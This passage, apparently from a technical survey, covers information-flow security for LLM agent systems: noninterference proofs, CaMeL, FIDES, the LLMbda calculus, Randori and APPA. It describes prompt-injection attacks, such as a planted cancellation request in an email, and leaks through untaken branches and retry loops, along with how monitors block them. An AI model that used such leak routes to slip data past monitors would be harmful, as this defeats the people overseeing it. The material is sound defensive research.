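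Under the *prohibitive* reading, prohibitions take precedence. An action a informs u only if dom(a) and u, combining what they are permitted to know, could establish that the policy permits it to. P and W cannot tell whether clearance has come, so P's request is not allowed to convey anything, and W must see the same thing in both runs. The system is insecure because it does not meet this requirement.

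The readings agree on every system if and only if the policy is *local*. A policy is local if, for any two subjects u and v, what they are permitted to know, taken together, always determines whether u may inform v. (The "only if" part ignores subjects that never act.) This holds, for example, if each sender always knows whom it may inform, or if one authority makes all the changes and may inform everyone about them.

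K's policy becomes local if K may inform P. The policy then explicitly permits W to learn of the clearance through P. If K's decision has to stay secret, the clearance is useless under the prohibitive reading. Eggert and van der Meyden prove that, under that reading, every policy is equivalent to some local policy that is at least as strict, and here the equivalent policy never lets P inform W.

Ana's search rule is local because P's permission ends when R's extract arrives, and P is the one who receives it. An administrator who silently edits the role table while agents are running creates the same problem as K.

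Oddly, adding a permission can also make a secure system insecure under the permissive reading, because the new permission can make two histories indistinguishable that the old policy distinguished. This can't happen under the prohibitive reading, or if the system was already secure under a local policy. That is a good reason to write local policies, since companies add permissions all the time.

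The same work compares these definitions with two earlier ones for changing policies, by Leslie and by Eggert with other co-authors. Both extend the intransitive purge, so they miss leaks about the order of actions, as in the case of the two reviewers. They also mishandle policy changes. Under Leslie's definition, removing a permission can make an insecure system secure. Under the other, a system with the same structure as Ana's search rule wrongly counts as leaking. If R delivers the extract and P then asks for a search, the purge deletes R's delivery, because nothing can carry it to W any longer. It then evaluates P's request under the original policy, which allowed it. To satisfy the definition, W would have to see a request that the monitor rightly refused.

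### Unwinding: checking one step at a time

All these definitions quantify over pairs of runs of any length. *Unwinding* replaces them with conditions on single steps. For each subject u, the person doing the proof chooses an equivalence relation on states, where s ≈_u t means roughly that u cannot tell s from t. Eggert and van der Meyden use three conditions:

- **Output consistency.** States that look alike to u give u the same observation: if s ≈_u t, then obs_u(s) = obs_u(t).
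- **Local respect for the policy.** An action by a subject that may not inform u leaves the state looking the same to u: if dom(a) may not inform u in state s, then s·a ≈_u s.
- **Weak step consistency.** If neither u nor the acting subject can tell two states apart, the same action leads to states that u cannot tell apart: if s ≈_u t and s ≈_dom(a) t, then s·a ≈_u t·a.

If such relations exist, the system is secure under the prohibitive reading, and therefore under the permissive one. The proof is by induction over steps. Deleting a forbidden action leaves the system in a state that looks the same to u. Later steps common to both runs keep the states looking the same to u unless the acting subject can tell them apart, in which case u may learn only what that subject is allowed to tell it.

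Here is Ana's search rule as a machine with four states. The first digit in each state's label is 1 once R has delivered its extract to P, and the second is 1 once W has received a search request. R may always inform P but may never inform W. P may not inform R in this small model.

| State | R delivers | P asks W | May P inform W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 01 | yes |
| 10 | 10 | 10 (refused) | no |
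| 01 | 11 | 01 | yes |
| 11 | 11 | 11 (refused) | no |

R observes the first digit, W the second, and P both. Two states look alike to a subject if the digits it observes are the same in both, so output consistency holds by definition.

The system satisfies local respect. R's delivery changes only the first digit, so W cannot observe it. P's requests never change the first digit, so R cannot observe them. In states 10 and 11, where P may not inform W, the monitor refuses P's request and the state stays the same.

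The rule satisfies weak step consistency. States 00 and 10 look alike to W, but a request from P changes 00 to 01 and leaves 10 unchanged, and W can tell 01 from 10. The condition allows this because P could already tell 00 from 10. In every other case where P acts, two states that look alike to P are the same state. When R delivers, states that look alike to both R and W are also the same state, and R always sees a 1 afterwards. All three conditions hold, so the rule is secure.

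Without the refusal, a request in state 10 leads to state 11. P may not inform W in state 10, so local respect requires 11 ≈_W 10. Output consistency then requires W to see the same value in both states, but W sees 1 in state 11 and 0 in state 10. No other choice of relations would avoid this contradiction, and the failing step shows where the leak is.

A less obvious failure can occur when the machine stays the same and only who knows what changes. Suppose R puts its extract in a shared store without telling P, P sees only the second digit, and R is no longer allowed to inform P. The monitor still refuses requests once the extract is in the store. States 00 and 10 now look alike to P and W by local respect. Weak step consistency then requires the results of P's request, 01 and 10, to look alike to W, but W sees 1 and 0. If the request gets through, W learns that R has not yet delivered the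 extract. This is acceptable under the permissive reading but a leak under the prohibitive one.

Error messages can also leak information. If the monitor tells P that it refused a request, P learns that the extract has arrived. Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service agents seemed to benefit from such messages, but a proof has to count them among P's observations.

Unwinding is also complete, meaning that a suitable set of relations exists for every secure system, though the system may first need rewriting so that each state records the whole history. For static policies, Eggert and colleagues give more elaborate conditions that apply to the system's original states and lead to their polynomial-time check. Eggert and van der Meyden leave the corresponding result for changing policies to future work.

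### What access control would have to cover

Access control can enforce a changing information-flow policy if it covers every object that can carry information between subjects. Eggert and van der Meyden describe a system by the objects that each subject may observe and alter in each state, and give six conditions under which the system is secure under the permissive reading. Strengthening one of these conditions also makes it secure under the prohibitive reading. The central condition is that if u can alter an object that v can observe, the policy must permit u to inform v. Ana's access table covers records, web pages and sending mail, but not messages between subjects. P's request to W is an object that P alters and W observes, so access control must check it in every state.

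Under another condition, an action can change the table to let a subject observe a new object only if whoever took the action could already observe that object. As with *DelegateGuard*'s grants, P therefore can't give R access to the records. The conditions also treat the list of what a subject may read as an object that the subject can observe, so changing the list gives the subject information.

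In a capability system inspired by Flume, a research operating system, each process has a set of secrecy tags, and one process may inform another only if the second has all of the first's tags. Adding or removing a tag requires a capability. If R has the tag `records` and P has none, R cannot inform P until P adds the tag. Once P has it, P can no longer inform W, which has no tags. If P could also remove the tag, it could resume its searches with the extract still in its context, so only the reviewer should hold the capability to remove it. Eggert and van der Meyden changed Flume's design considerably to make the proof work, and they note that many earlier proposals of this type contain hidden channels.

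### Any number of participants

The unwinding proof covers three subjects, and its general form assumes a fixed, finite set of them. But a planner may start two record readers today and twenty tomorrow. *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops* (Finkbeiner et al., 2017) gives a method for proving a workflow secure for any number of participants at once.

Their main example is a conference system in which committee members must learn nothing about the reviews of papers for which they have a conflict of interest. In slightly simplified notation, the workflow is:

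```
forall x, p may:   true -> Conflict += (x, p)
forall x, p may:   not Conflict(x, p) -> Assigned += (x, p)
forall x, p, r:    Assigned(x, p) and Input(x, p, r) -> Review += (x, p, r)
loop {
  forall x, y, p, r:  Assigned(x, p) and Review(y, p, r) -> Seen += (x, y, p, r)
  forall x, p, r may: Assigned(x, p) and Input(x, p, r) -> Review += (x, p, r)
}
```

Each line applies to all members x and y, papers p and reviews r at the same time. `may` means that members choose whether to take the step. `Input` supplies the secret text. The loop is the discussion phase, in which members read one another's reviews and revise their own.

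The policy is a formula about pairs of runs, π and π′. Leaving out some detail, it requires that for all π and π′ that follow the same path through the workflow, and for every member a:

if a makes the same choices in both runs, and all inputs that a is entitled to learn are the same, then a observes the same throughout.

A separate condition determines which inputs *a* may learn, in this case the reviews of papers for which *a* has declared no conflict. This is declassification. The condition can refer to the current state, so the set of permitted inputs can change during the run.

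The result also depends on how the other participants use what they learn. Finkbeiner and Seidl distinguish *stubborn* agents from *causal* ones. A stubborn agent makes the same choices in both runs, whatever it has read, so it passes no information on. A causal agent may behave differently once its own observations differ. A language model that reads records and then writes messages should count as causal, because its output can depend on anything in its context.

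The conference system is secure if all members are stubborn, but a single causal member makes an attack possible. Suppose member a₁ has a conflict with paper p₁. Both a₁ and a₂ review p₂, and a₂ also reviews p₁. During the discussion, a₂ pastes the review of p₁ into the review of p₂, where a₁ reads it. Finkbeiner and Seidl point out that a₂ could also send the review by email, which no workflow can prevent. They suggest assigning papers so that nobody who reviews p₁ shares another paper with someone who has a conflict with p₁. In an agent system, the counterpart of a₂ is a record reader that works on two customers' files and reports to two planners.

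The method finds such attacks automatically by translating the workflow and the negation of the policy into one formula of first-order temporal logic, which can express statements such as "at every later step, every member…". The two runs become two individuals in the logic. A violation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula, but one can for formulas in which, for each kind of individual, "there exists" comes before every "for all" and outside the temporal operators. Any violation then needs only as many individuals as the formula names. Four members, two papers and two reviews are enough for the conference with one causal member, so if no violation exists at that size, none exists at any size. The tool can then write out each "for all" as a finite list of cases, which produces a formula that an ordinary temporal-logic solver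 can check.

Two restrictions keep a workflow within this class. The workflow must be *non-omitting*, meaning that every update records all the variables in its line, and its conditions contain no quantifiers. A line that marks a report as ready once some reader has finished breaks this rule because it does not record which reader it was. The number of causal agents must also have a fixed limit, though there may be any number of stubborn ones. Dropping either restriction makes the question undecidable in general, like the general question of access safety. An earlier method can handle loop-free workflows in which every agent is causal, but loops let a secret travel through a chain of agents of any length. A planner that can start any number of model-driven subagents and keep exchanging messages with them is in the undecidable case, so a developer who wants this kind of check must limit the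 number of subagents.

The tool, NIWO, handled the realistic examples in under 100 seconds each.

| Workflow | Steps | Causal agents | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notebook | 2 | 0 | safe | 0.18 s |
| Shared notebook | 2 | 1 | safe | 2.92 s |
| Conference | 5 | 0 | safe | 2.50 s |
| Conference | 5 | 1 | unsafe | 91.86 s |
| University grades | 3 | 0 | safe | 0.01 s |
| University grades | 3 | 2 | unsafe | 1.28 s |

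These workflows are very small, and the computation needed to verify them grows quickly. One causal agent made the conference formula about eight times as large, from 1,089 to 8,771 symbols. Verification did not finish within 20 minutes for an artificial workflow with four relations of increasing size, all about the same kind of agent. When each position in a relation had its own kind of agent, verifying a workflow with ten such relations took nine seconds. Separating record readers from web readers and mail senders may therefore make verification faster as well as limit access.

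Before the run, the workflow's author fixes the steps, their possible order, the conditions for each step and the kinds of agents that take part. There can be any number of agents, but nobody can add a new kind of step or agent during the run. An agent can choose only whether to take an optional step and which data to use in it. All agents move through the steps together, unlike subagents that work at their own pace.

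The policy compares only runs that follow the same path, on the assumption that someone outside the workflow, such as the conference chair, decides when a loop ends. In Ana's system, P would make that decision, and P has read the records. If P ends its web research early because the customer is in debt, W can learn this from the number of requests it receives. A proof that treats P as the outside controller will miss this leak. To catch it, the model has to make P a causal agent and turn each call to W into a step that P may take or skip.

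## Applying information-flow proofs to programs that call language models

In the four-state machine above, anyone can see which digit each step reads, but nobody can yet reliably trace which words in a language model's context shaped which part of its reply. As in FORGE's event graph, the reply therefore counts as depending on everything in the context and gets the combined label of all that text.

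### The label of P's context

Let U mark untrusted data and S secret data. A label is a set of these marks. Ana's message carries none (∅), a web page carries {U}, a customer record carries {S}, and text that may depend on both carries {U, S}. Combined data carries the union of its sources' labels, called their *join* and written ⊔. Under Ana's two flow rules, a request to W must not carry S, and the address that M receives must not carry U. The body of the report may carry both marks.

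The table shows the labels during a call to R and its return, first with R as a role inside P's own context and then with R in a separate context.

| Step | One context for P and R | P's context, R separate | R's separate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's request arrives | ∅ | ∅ | – |
| 2. W's digest arrives | ∅ ⊔ {U} = {U} | ∅ ⊔ {U} = {U} | – |
| 3. P gives R its task | {U} | {U} | {U} |
| 4. R reads the payment history | {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S} | {U} | {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S} |
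| 5. R returns its extract | {U, S} | {U} ⊔ {U, S} = {U, S} | closed |

With one context, P cannot query W after step 4, and M rejects any address P writes after step 2, even if it exactly matches the one Ana typed.

Giving R a separate context has limited benefit. While R works, P's context still carries only {U}, so P may send W another request. But R's context starts at {U} because P wrote the task after reading the digest, and once P receives the extract, P's context has the same label as in the first run.

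The gain lasts only if the extract stays out of P's context. The software can store the extract under a name such as x and show P only the name. If it stores W's digest as y in the same way, P's context keeps the label ∅ throughout. P can then write Ana's address into the call to M, and another model, which has no tools, can write the body of the report from x and y. The address has the label ∅ and the body has the label {U, S}, and M accepts both.

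### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 keep data out of the planner's context in this way. Both build on the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program before any outside data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from a web page, it sends the page to the quarantined model, which returns a value. The interpreter labels each value with the sources that influenced it and the parties who may read it, and sensitive tools check these labels before they act. In Ana's case, P would write a program that fetches the news and the payment history, has the quarantined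 model write the report, and mails it to the address in her message. A hostile page could corrupt the report, but it could not add a call to the program or change the address.

FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the planner selects one call at a time and can react to results. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), it hides a tool's result in a variable only when the result would change the label of the planner's context. If the planner needs to know something about a hidden result, the quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy engine outside the models checks the labels on each consequential call against the policy before the call runs.

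The two designs suit different tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contains. Other tasks are data dependent, and a planner that can only pass variables around cannot complete them. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is data dependent because the planner has to learn what is on the list before it can act. Ana's report becomes data dependent if P must follow up a subsidiary that W discovers.

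With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, not counting two that its policies don't cover. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery lowered utility by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. Every planner, including FIDES, let some attacks through when nothing checked the calls, so hiding data was not enough by itself.

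The systems differ more in what their designers have proved. CaMeL has no soundness theorem for its interpreter, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but it covers only one agent loop, in which the tools can vary but the control structure is fixed. For secrets, FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property that covers data copied or computed from a secret but not what an observer can infer from the program's choices. Explicit secrecy therefore permits the adaptive planner described earlier, whose search terms depended on the balance without copying it.

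### A leak through the branch not taken

Labelling both the data and the program's choices sounds like a complete remedy, and CaMeL's interpreter does track choices. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show how a secret still gets out. Here is their example, adapted to Ana's task:

```
late = True
paid = True
if balance > 0: paid = False
if paid:        late = False
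if late:        search("Tarn Bakery insolvency")
```

The interpreter raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it under a secret condition, but it can do this only for assignments the program executes.

| | Balance €4,200 | Balance €0 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | `paid` is False, label {S} | `paid` is True, label ∅ |
| After line 4 | `late` is True, label ∅ | `late` is False, label ∅ |
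| Line 5 | search goes out | no search |

In the first run, the program skips the assignment in line 4, so nothing raises the label of `late`. In the second run, it runs the assignment, but `paid` still has the label ∅. Either way, `late` ends up public and reveals whether the customer owes money. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

One standard remedy is to refuse any write to a public variable under a secret condition. The first run then stops at line 3, the second run ends without a search, and W receives nothing in either case. Someone who can see whether the run stopped still learns one bit about the balance.

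Leaking one bit may be tolerable, but repeated attempts can leak many. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python retry loop that carries no labels. Each attempt can reveal whether the policy blocked it, and the next can test something else. A program that halves the possible range each time would need fourteen attempts to find a balance below €16,384 to the nearest euro.

### Conversations as part of the program

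Garby, Gordon and Sands express the retry loop, the planner and the quarantined model in one small language, the LLMbda calculus, and prove a theorem about every program in it. Ordinary variables never change. A program can overwrite only the current conversation with the model, which has its own label.

| Construct | What happens to the conversation | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send e` | the value of `e` goes on the end | the conversation's label joins with the value's |
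| `recv` | the model's reply goes on the end, and the interpreter parses it and runs it | whatever the reply computes carries at least the conversation's label |
| `fork e` | `e` runs on a copy, and then the original returns | the result keeps its label, and the conversation gets its old label back |
| `clear` | it becomes empty | its label drops to that of the program's current choices |

The label pc collects the marks on every condition that led the program to its current step. A step may change a conversation only if pc is at or below the conversation's label. This rule applies the refusal described above to conversations. One test program first tells the model to remember "x = false", then uses a secret condition to determine whether to tell it "x = true". The interpreter stops the program at the second message.

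The rule for `recv` deals with hijacked models. A model's reply may contain code, which an attacker may have effectively written. This code runs with pc equal to the conversation's label, so everything it computes carries at least that label. The theorem holds regardless of what the code contains.

The dual-LLM pattern becomes a short function in this language. Leaving out error handling, and writing `@` for a `send` followed by a `recv`, Ana's task could look like this:

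```
let ask     = \prompt. fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)
let digest  = ask ("Summarise this news: " + pages)           # {U}
let extract = ask ("List the late payments: " + history)      # {S}
let body    = ask ("Write the report: " + digest + extract)   # {U, S}
send_mail address body
```

Each call to `ask` copies the conversation, empties the copy, uses it once and throws it away. P's own conversation receives none of the text and keeps the label ∅.

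Garby and colleagues ran a comparable task, in which a user asks for a meeting reminder but the email about the meeting contains a planted request to send a cancellation. An agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation. An agent that wrote its program before reading the email sent the reminder, with a subject and body that the email could not affect. The recipient's address came from the email, so it was labeled {U}, and the attacker could still have influenced it. The theorem covers only what the tool's author decided to check, which in their mail tool was the subject and body. Ana's tool has to check the address.

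### The noninterference theorem

The usual comparison of two runs needs adjusting because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. The theorem is that if two starting points differ only in data that an observer may not see, that observer is equally likely to see any given result from either one, apart from differences that arise because some runs never produce a result. This gives a guarantee about leaks when the observer sees everything except secrets, and about manipulation when the observer sees only trusted values.

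For the precise version, let C be a conversation and e a program. ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ assigns a probability to each possible pair of final conversation and final value. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder belongs to runs that go on forever or that the interpreter stops. For an observer at level m, who sees only what carries a label at or below m, ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ adds together the outcomes that look the same. Two such assignments μ and ν are *compatible*, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third, ω, with a total of at most 1, that gives every outcome at least as much probability as μ and ν do. The theorem states that for every m,

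if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ,

where ∼ₘ means that the observer cannot tell the two apart. The full name is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI.

Suppose P tosses a coin to decide whether W searches for news or for company accounts, and the customer's balance affects only how often the interpreter stops the run.

| | News | Accounts | No result |
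|---|---|---|---|
| Balance €0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Balance €4,200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ω | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Here ω is the coin toss without any stopping, and it covers both rows, so they are compatible. If the balance influences the choice itself, the probabilities of news and accounts might be 0.7 and 0.2 in one case and 0.4 and 0.5 in the other. Any ω would then need at least 0.7 for news and 0.5 for accounts. These add up to 1.2, but total probability cannot exceed 1, so the program violates the definition.

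Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required equal odds among the runs that finish. The coin toss also shows why that definition fails. News makes up 62.5% of the finished runs in the first row and 44.4% in the second, so the odds differ even though P's choice never depended on the balance.

If every run finishes, compatible assignments are equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the differences) is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the table, the distance and this average are both 0.15. So a program that the interpreter rarely stops can leak only a little in one run. The theorem doesn't cover an outside script that restarts the agent after each refusal, because that script is not part of e.

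The proof constructs ω directly, using a second set of rules that skip a computation as soon as its label rises above m and put an empty value in its place. Skipping never lowers the probability of an outcome the observer can see, because the skipped part can no longer get stuck. The rules give the same result from both starting points because they never use the data that differs between them, and the probabilities under these rules add up to at most 1. These three facts make the common result the ω that the definition requires. Older proofs cut the secret parts out of the program text in advance, which is impossible here because the model writes some of the program during the run.

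### Endorsement

Many tasks need to treat a value from an untrusted source as trusted. In one of the LLMbda examples, the quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories, and the category becomes the subject of the reply. The mail tool rejects this subject because it carries the label {U}. The program can remove U by writing `endorse [] category`. With n categories, the attacker still controls up to log₂ n bits of the subject line (two bits for four categories) but cannot insert text.

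`endorse` replaces only the trust part of the label. If R's extract carries {U, S}, endorsing it leaves {S}. A second theorem, *insulated* TIPNI, guarantees that the first theorem still holds for an observer who ignores the trust marks, however many endorsements the program makes and whatever an attacker puts into the untrusted inputs. Swapping the two parts of the label turns `endorse` into declassification, which removes S and preserves the guarantee about trust.

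A careless endorsement can still do harm. Suppose P endorses a wrong address that W found. The payment history keeps its S mark, but M's rule allows secret text to go to the right recipient, and M would now accept the wrong address as trusted. The theorem still holds, because the mail was a permitted release. M therefore still needs the rule that ties the recipient to Ana's own message.

In LLMbda, a model may write `endorse` into the code it generates. Garby and colleagues describe two ways to restrict this. One prevents endorsed code from creating code with further endorsements, and the other limits endorsement to values from a small fixed set. Both change parameters of the system, and the theorems still hold. Both are also optional, and without them a planner can use `endorse` without restriction.

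### The proofs in Lean

All of this is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The same code defines the calculus, proves the theorems and runs the agents. The interpreter is a deterministic function that looks up the model's replies in an *oracle*, a table with an answer for every possible question. Besides the two security theorems, the code includes a proof that if the table's entries are drawn at random from the model's distribution, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the definition of ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ assigns. According to Garby, Gordon and Sands, this is the first software for running a language-model agent to have machine-checked security theorems about the executable itself.

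In a live run, the oracle is a network call to a commercial model, and Lean treats it as an unknown fixed function. The theorem about the interpreter thus assumes that a real service behaves like independent draws from one distribution per conversation. The calculus also has no real tools. Bank accounts, files and web pages are values inside the program, and someone must label them correctly at the start.

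### Results on the banking tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote Randori, an agent in the calculus, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Retry loops are awkward under label tracking because one failed attempt on real data would taint every later attempt. Randori therefore tests and revises its program on invented data until it works. It then writes the final program, including any endorsements, and only that program accesses the real account.

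Pairing 16 tasks with 9 attacks gave 144 combinations, each run three times. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain. The last column covers the other 47, where the program could plausibly do what the attacker wants.

| System | Model | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacks resisted, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
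| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36/48 | 281/432 | 139/141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36/48 | 274/432 | 141/141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31/48 | 257/432 | 141/141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30/48 | 260/432 | 141/141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26/48 | 243/432 | 141/141 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32/48 | 96/135 | 141/141 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34/48 | 104/144 | 138/141 |
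| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18/48 | 70/233 | 134/134 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18/48 | 148/357 | 141/141 |

Randori, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks. Turning on CaMeL's checks cut the share of tasks it completed roughly in half, to 37.5%. Randori failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same combination of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay what it specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The monitor blocks this payment unless the program has endorsed the file, as it had here, and a label cannot show whether the bill in the file is real.

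Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a slightly looser form, which may explain part of the gap. With 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so without attacks the error ranges overlap even between Randori and CaMeL with checks on. The ranges under attack don't overlap, but many of CaMeL's attacked runs never completed, and the table includes only those that did. A score of 141 out of 141 is compatible with a true resistance rate of 92.4%.

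This benchmark is also a weak test of label tracking, because planning before reading stopped 279 of the 282 harder attacks even with CaMeL's checks off. The effect of strict checks on task completion is easier to see. TypeGuard, a Haskell system that the same work discusses, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

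### How labels accumulate

Marks accumulate unless someone deliberately removes them, and in a system of several agents they also spread with every message. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread to find out how much a better arrangement of agents can achieve before anyone has to remove a mark.

Gregory and colleagues ran a simulation that used no language model. Each agent is a point in a network, has its own tools, and stores the highest label it has encountered. A task is a random set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which need the output of others. A chosen number of calls introduce a high label. When one call needs another's output, the data travels between their agents by the shortest route, and every agent on the way takes on the data's label. The researchers tested 1,000 such tasks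 on four standard layouts and five random networks, running each task up to 10,000 times with the steps in different orders.

The loss is defined as the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one. Some loss is unavoidable, since four sensitive calls among twenty make it at least 20%. The *excess loss* is the loss beyond that of an ideal network for the same task, which has a direct link between every two agents that need each other's data and no other links.

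With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which every message goes through a central agent, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent is linked to every other, matched the ideal. Across the nine networks, the loss fell as the share of possible links in use rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. The loss rose with the average distance between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Nine networks is a small sample, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since an agent that only forwards a message still picks up its label and passes it on with everything it sends later.

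Ana's system is a star with P in the middle. R's extract goes through P on its way to M, though P doesn't need the text. A direct link from R to M would keep the label from reaching P, but the monitor would have to check one more link.

More agents also reduced the loss, because separate contexts keep labels from spreading. But the number of links can grow much faster than the number of agents. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, as Ana's table does with R, lowered the loss in every layout. It helped the ideal network most, so the other layouts' excess loss over the ideal rose.

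These figures do not measure how many tasks fail. In Ana's task, M always runs under a high label, as the policy allows, but the simulation counts that call as lost. Gregory and colleagues' more robust conclusion is that even the ideal network has losses, so someone eventually has to decide which marks to remove.

### Disposable branches

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that consist of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. It proves that if the monitor refuses an agent's call because the recipient may not read the data, or because the data are not trusted enough, the agent cannot fix the problem by reading more data in search of evidence. Each read can only keep or shrink the set of permitted readers, and keep or lower the level of trust.

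APPA, their monitor, therefore gives the agent a list of steps that could help. A registered authority may approve this one call, exactly as written. A registered program may clean the data, for example by removing names. If an earlier step is missing, such as a log entry, the agent can complete it. If a read would lower the label of the main context, the agent can do it in a *child branch*.

A child branch begins with a copy of the parent's conversation and the parent's label. By contrast, `ask` in the LLMbda program above empties the copy first. The child needs the parent's label because it could otherwise send out secrets that the parent had already read. Whatever the child reads then affects only the child's label, so the parent's label doesn't change if the parent discards the branch. If the child returns a value, the parent's label combines with the label of that value.

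Before the child reads anything, the parent can also restrict its answer to a narrow format that excludes free text, such as yes or no, a number within limits, or one item from a list. P might let a child read three web pages and return "merger", "lawsuit", "insolvency" or "none". A hostile page can still make the child return the wrong word, and the choice among four words can still leak two bits about a secret. Passing the format check therefore neither makes the answer trusted nor declassifies it, and someone has to decide in advance what label such an answer deserves. Discarding a branch also does not undo its actions, such as sending a message.

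APPA also checks a call against the label the call would produce. For example, a single tool might read a confidential file and mail it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so a monitor that checks only the current label would allow the call. APPA adds the file's label before checking, so it blocks the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded. They compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios.

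| Bench-Corp, range over three models and two prompt styles | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| APPA's tools without the guard | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| FIDES, checks only | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES with hidden variables and quarantine | 36–46% | 27–35% |

The FIDES rows are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both the Bench-Corp benchmark and the FIDES policies, and those policies leave out several rules that the benchmark tests, including exact recipients and the order of steps. They also say they designed Bench-Corp together with APPA. On AgentThreatBench, which others wrote, APPA again let no attack through in 720 episodes and completed 64.2–76.7% of the tasks. With one of the three models, the simpler FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA, 72.5% against 64.2% under ordinary prompts.

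A test with parts of APPA removed is more informative. With one model, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. Without child branches it completed 56.5%, and without the suggested remedies it completed 35%. No attack succeeded in any version, so refusing calls was enough to stop these attacks, while the branches and remedies helped APPA complete more tasks. The remaining guarantee is that every exception has an approval on record, which Kravchenko and colleagues distinguish from noninterference.

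### What P needs to know

Whether to isolate R, declassify its result or accept refusals depends mostly on what information about R's extract P needs in order to choose its next call.

If P doesn't need to know anything about the extract, isolation is best. The extract stays in a variable, P's label doesn't change, and the noninterference theorem applies without exceptions, provided that which agent P calls next doesn't depend on the extract. But P cannot detect when R has fetched the wrong file.

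P may instead need one small fact, such as whether the customer pays late, to decide whether to search for insolvency notices. The search itself reveals the answer, so declassifying it means letting strangers learn it. A yes-or-no format limits how much each answer discloses but not the number of questions, so an agent that works through a thousand customers will disclose a thousand answers.

If P needs the text itself, it must not use the web after reading it. This is no problem for Ana's report as long as P does its research first. The restriction would seriously hinder a task that alternates between records and web searches, such as comparing each late payment with that week's news. The monitor would refuse every search after P read the first record, and Ana would have to approve the searches one at a time or do without them.

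## Checking the software that enforces the policy

The four-state model of Ana's search rule met all three unwinding conditions, but a real monitor is a program with caches, queues and retries that the model leaves out. A mistake in any of them can allow a search that the model blocks.

Suppose a programmer speeds up the monitor by having it store its answers. After allowing one call from P to W, it allows every later one without checking the state again. P asks W for news, R delivers the payment history, and P then asks W to search for "Tarn Bakery insolvency". The monitor reuses its stored answer and allows the request. The proof about the four-state model is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this program.

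It would apply if the program *refined* the model, meaning that every step the program can take matches a step the model permits. To check this, one pairs the program's states with the model's and compares them step by step. In the table, the first digit again shows whether R has delivered its extract, and the second shows whether W has received a request.

| Step | Program | Specification | Match |
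|---|---|---|---|
| P asks W | sends the request, 00 → 01 | sends the request, 00 → 01 | yes |
| R delivers | 01 → 11 | 01 → 11 | yes |
| P asks W again | sends the request, 11 → 11 | refuses, 11 → 11 | no |

The states match in every row because the second digit is already 1 when P asks again. Only the *event* (what the step does to the outside world) differs, so the comparison has to cover events as well as states.

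Refinement restricts a program to behavior its specification permits, but doesn't require the program to do everything the specification permits. A monitor that refused every request would refine any specification that always permits a refusal, so someone has to test separately that the monitor still lets Ana's report go out.

Information-flow proofs need extra care if the specification leaves a choice open. If W may receive either of two searches, a program that chooses between them based on the customer's balance takes only permitted steps but still leaks information about the balance, as the adaptive planner did. The four-state model avoids this problem because each action has exactly one result in each state.

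### A model that may do anything

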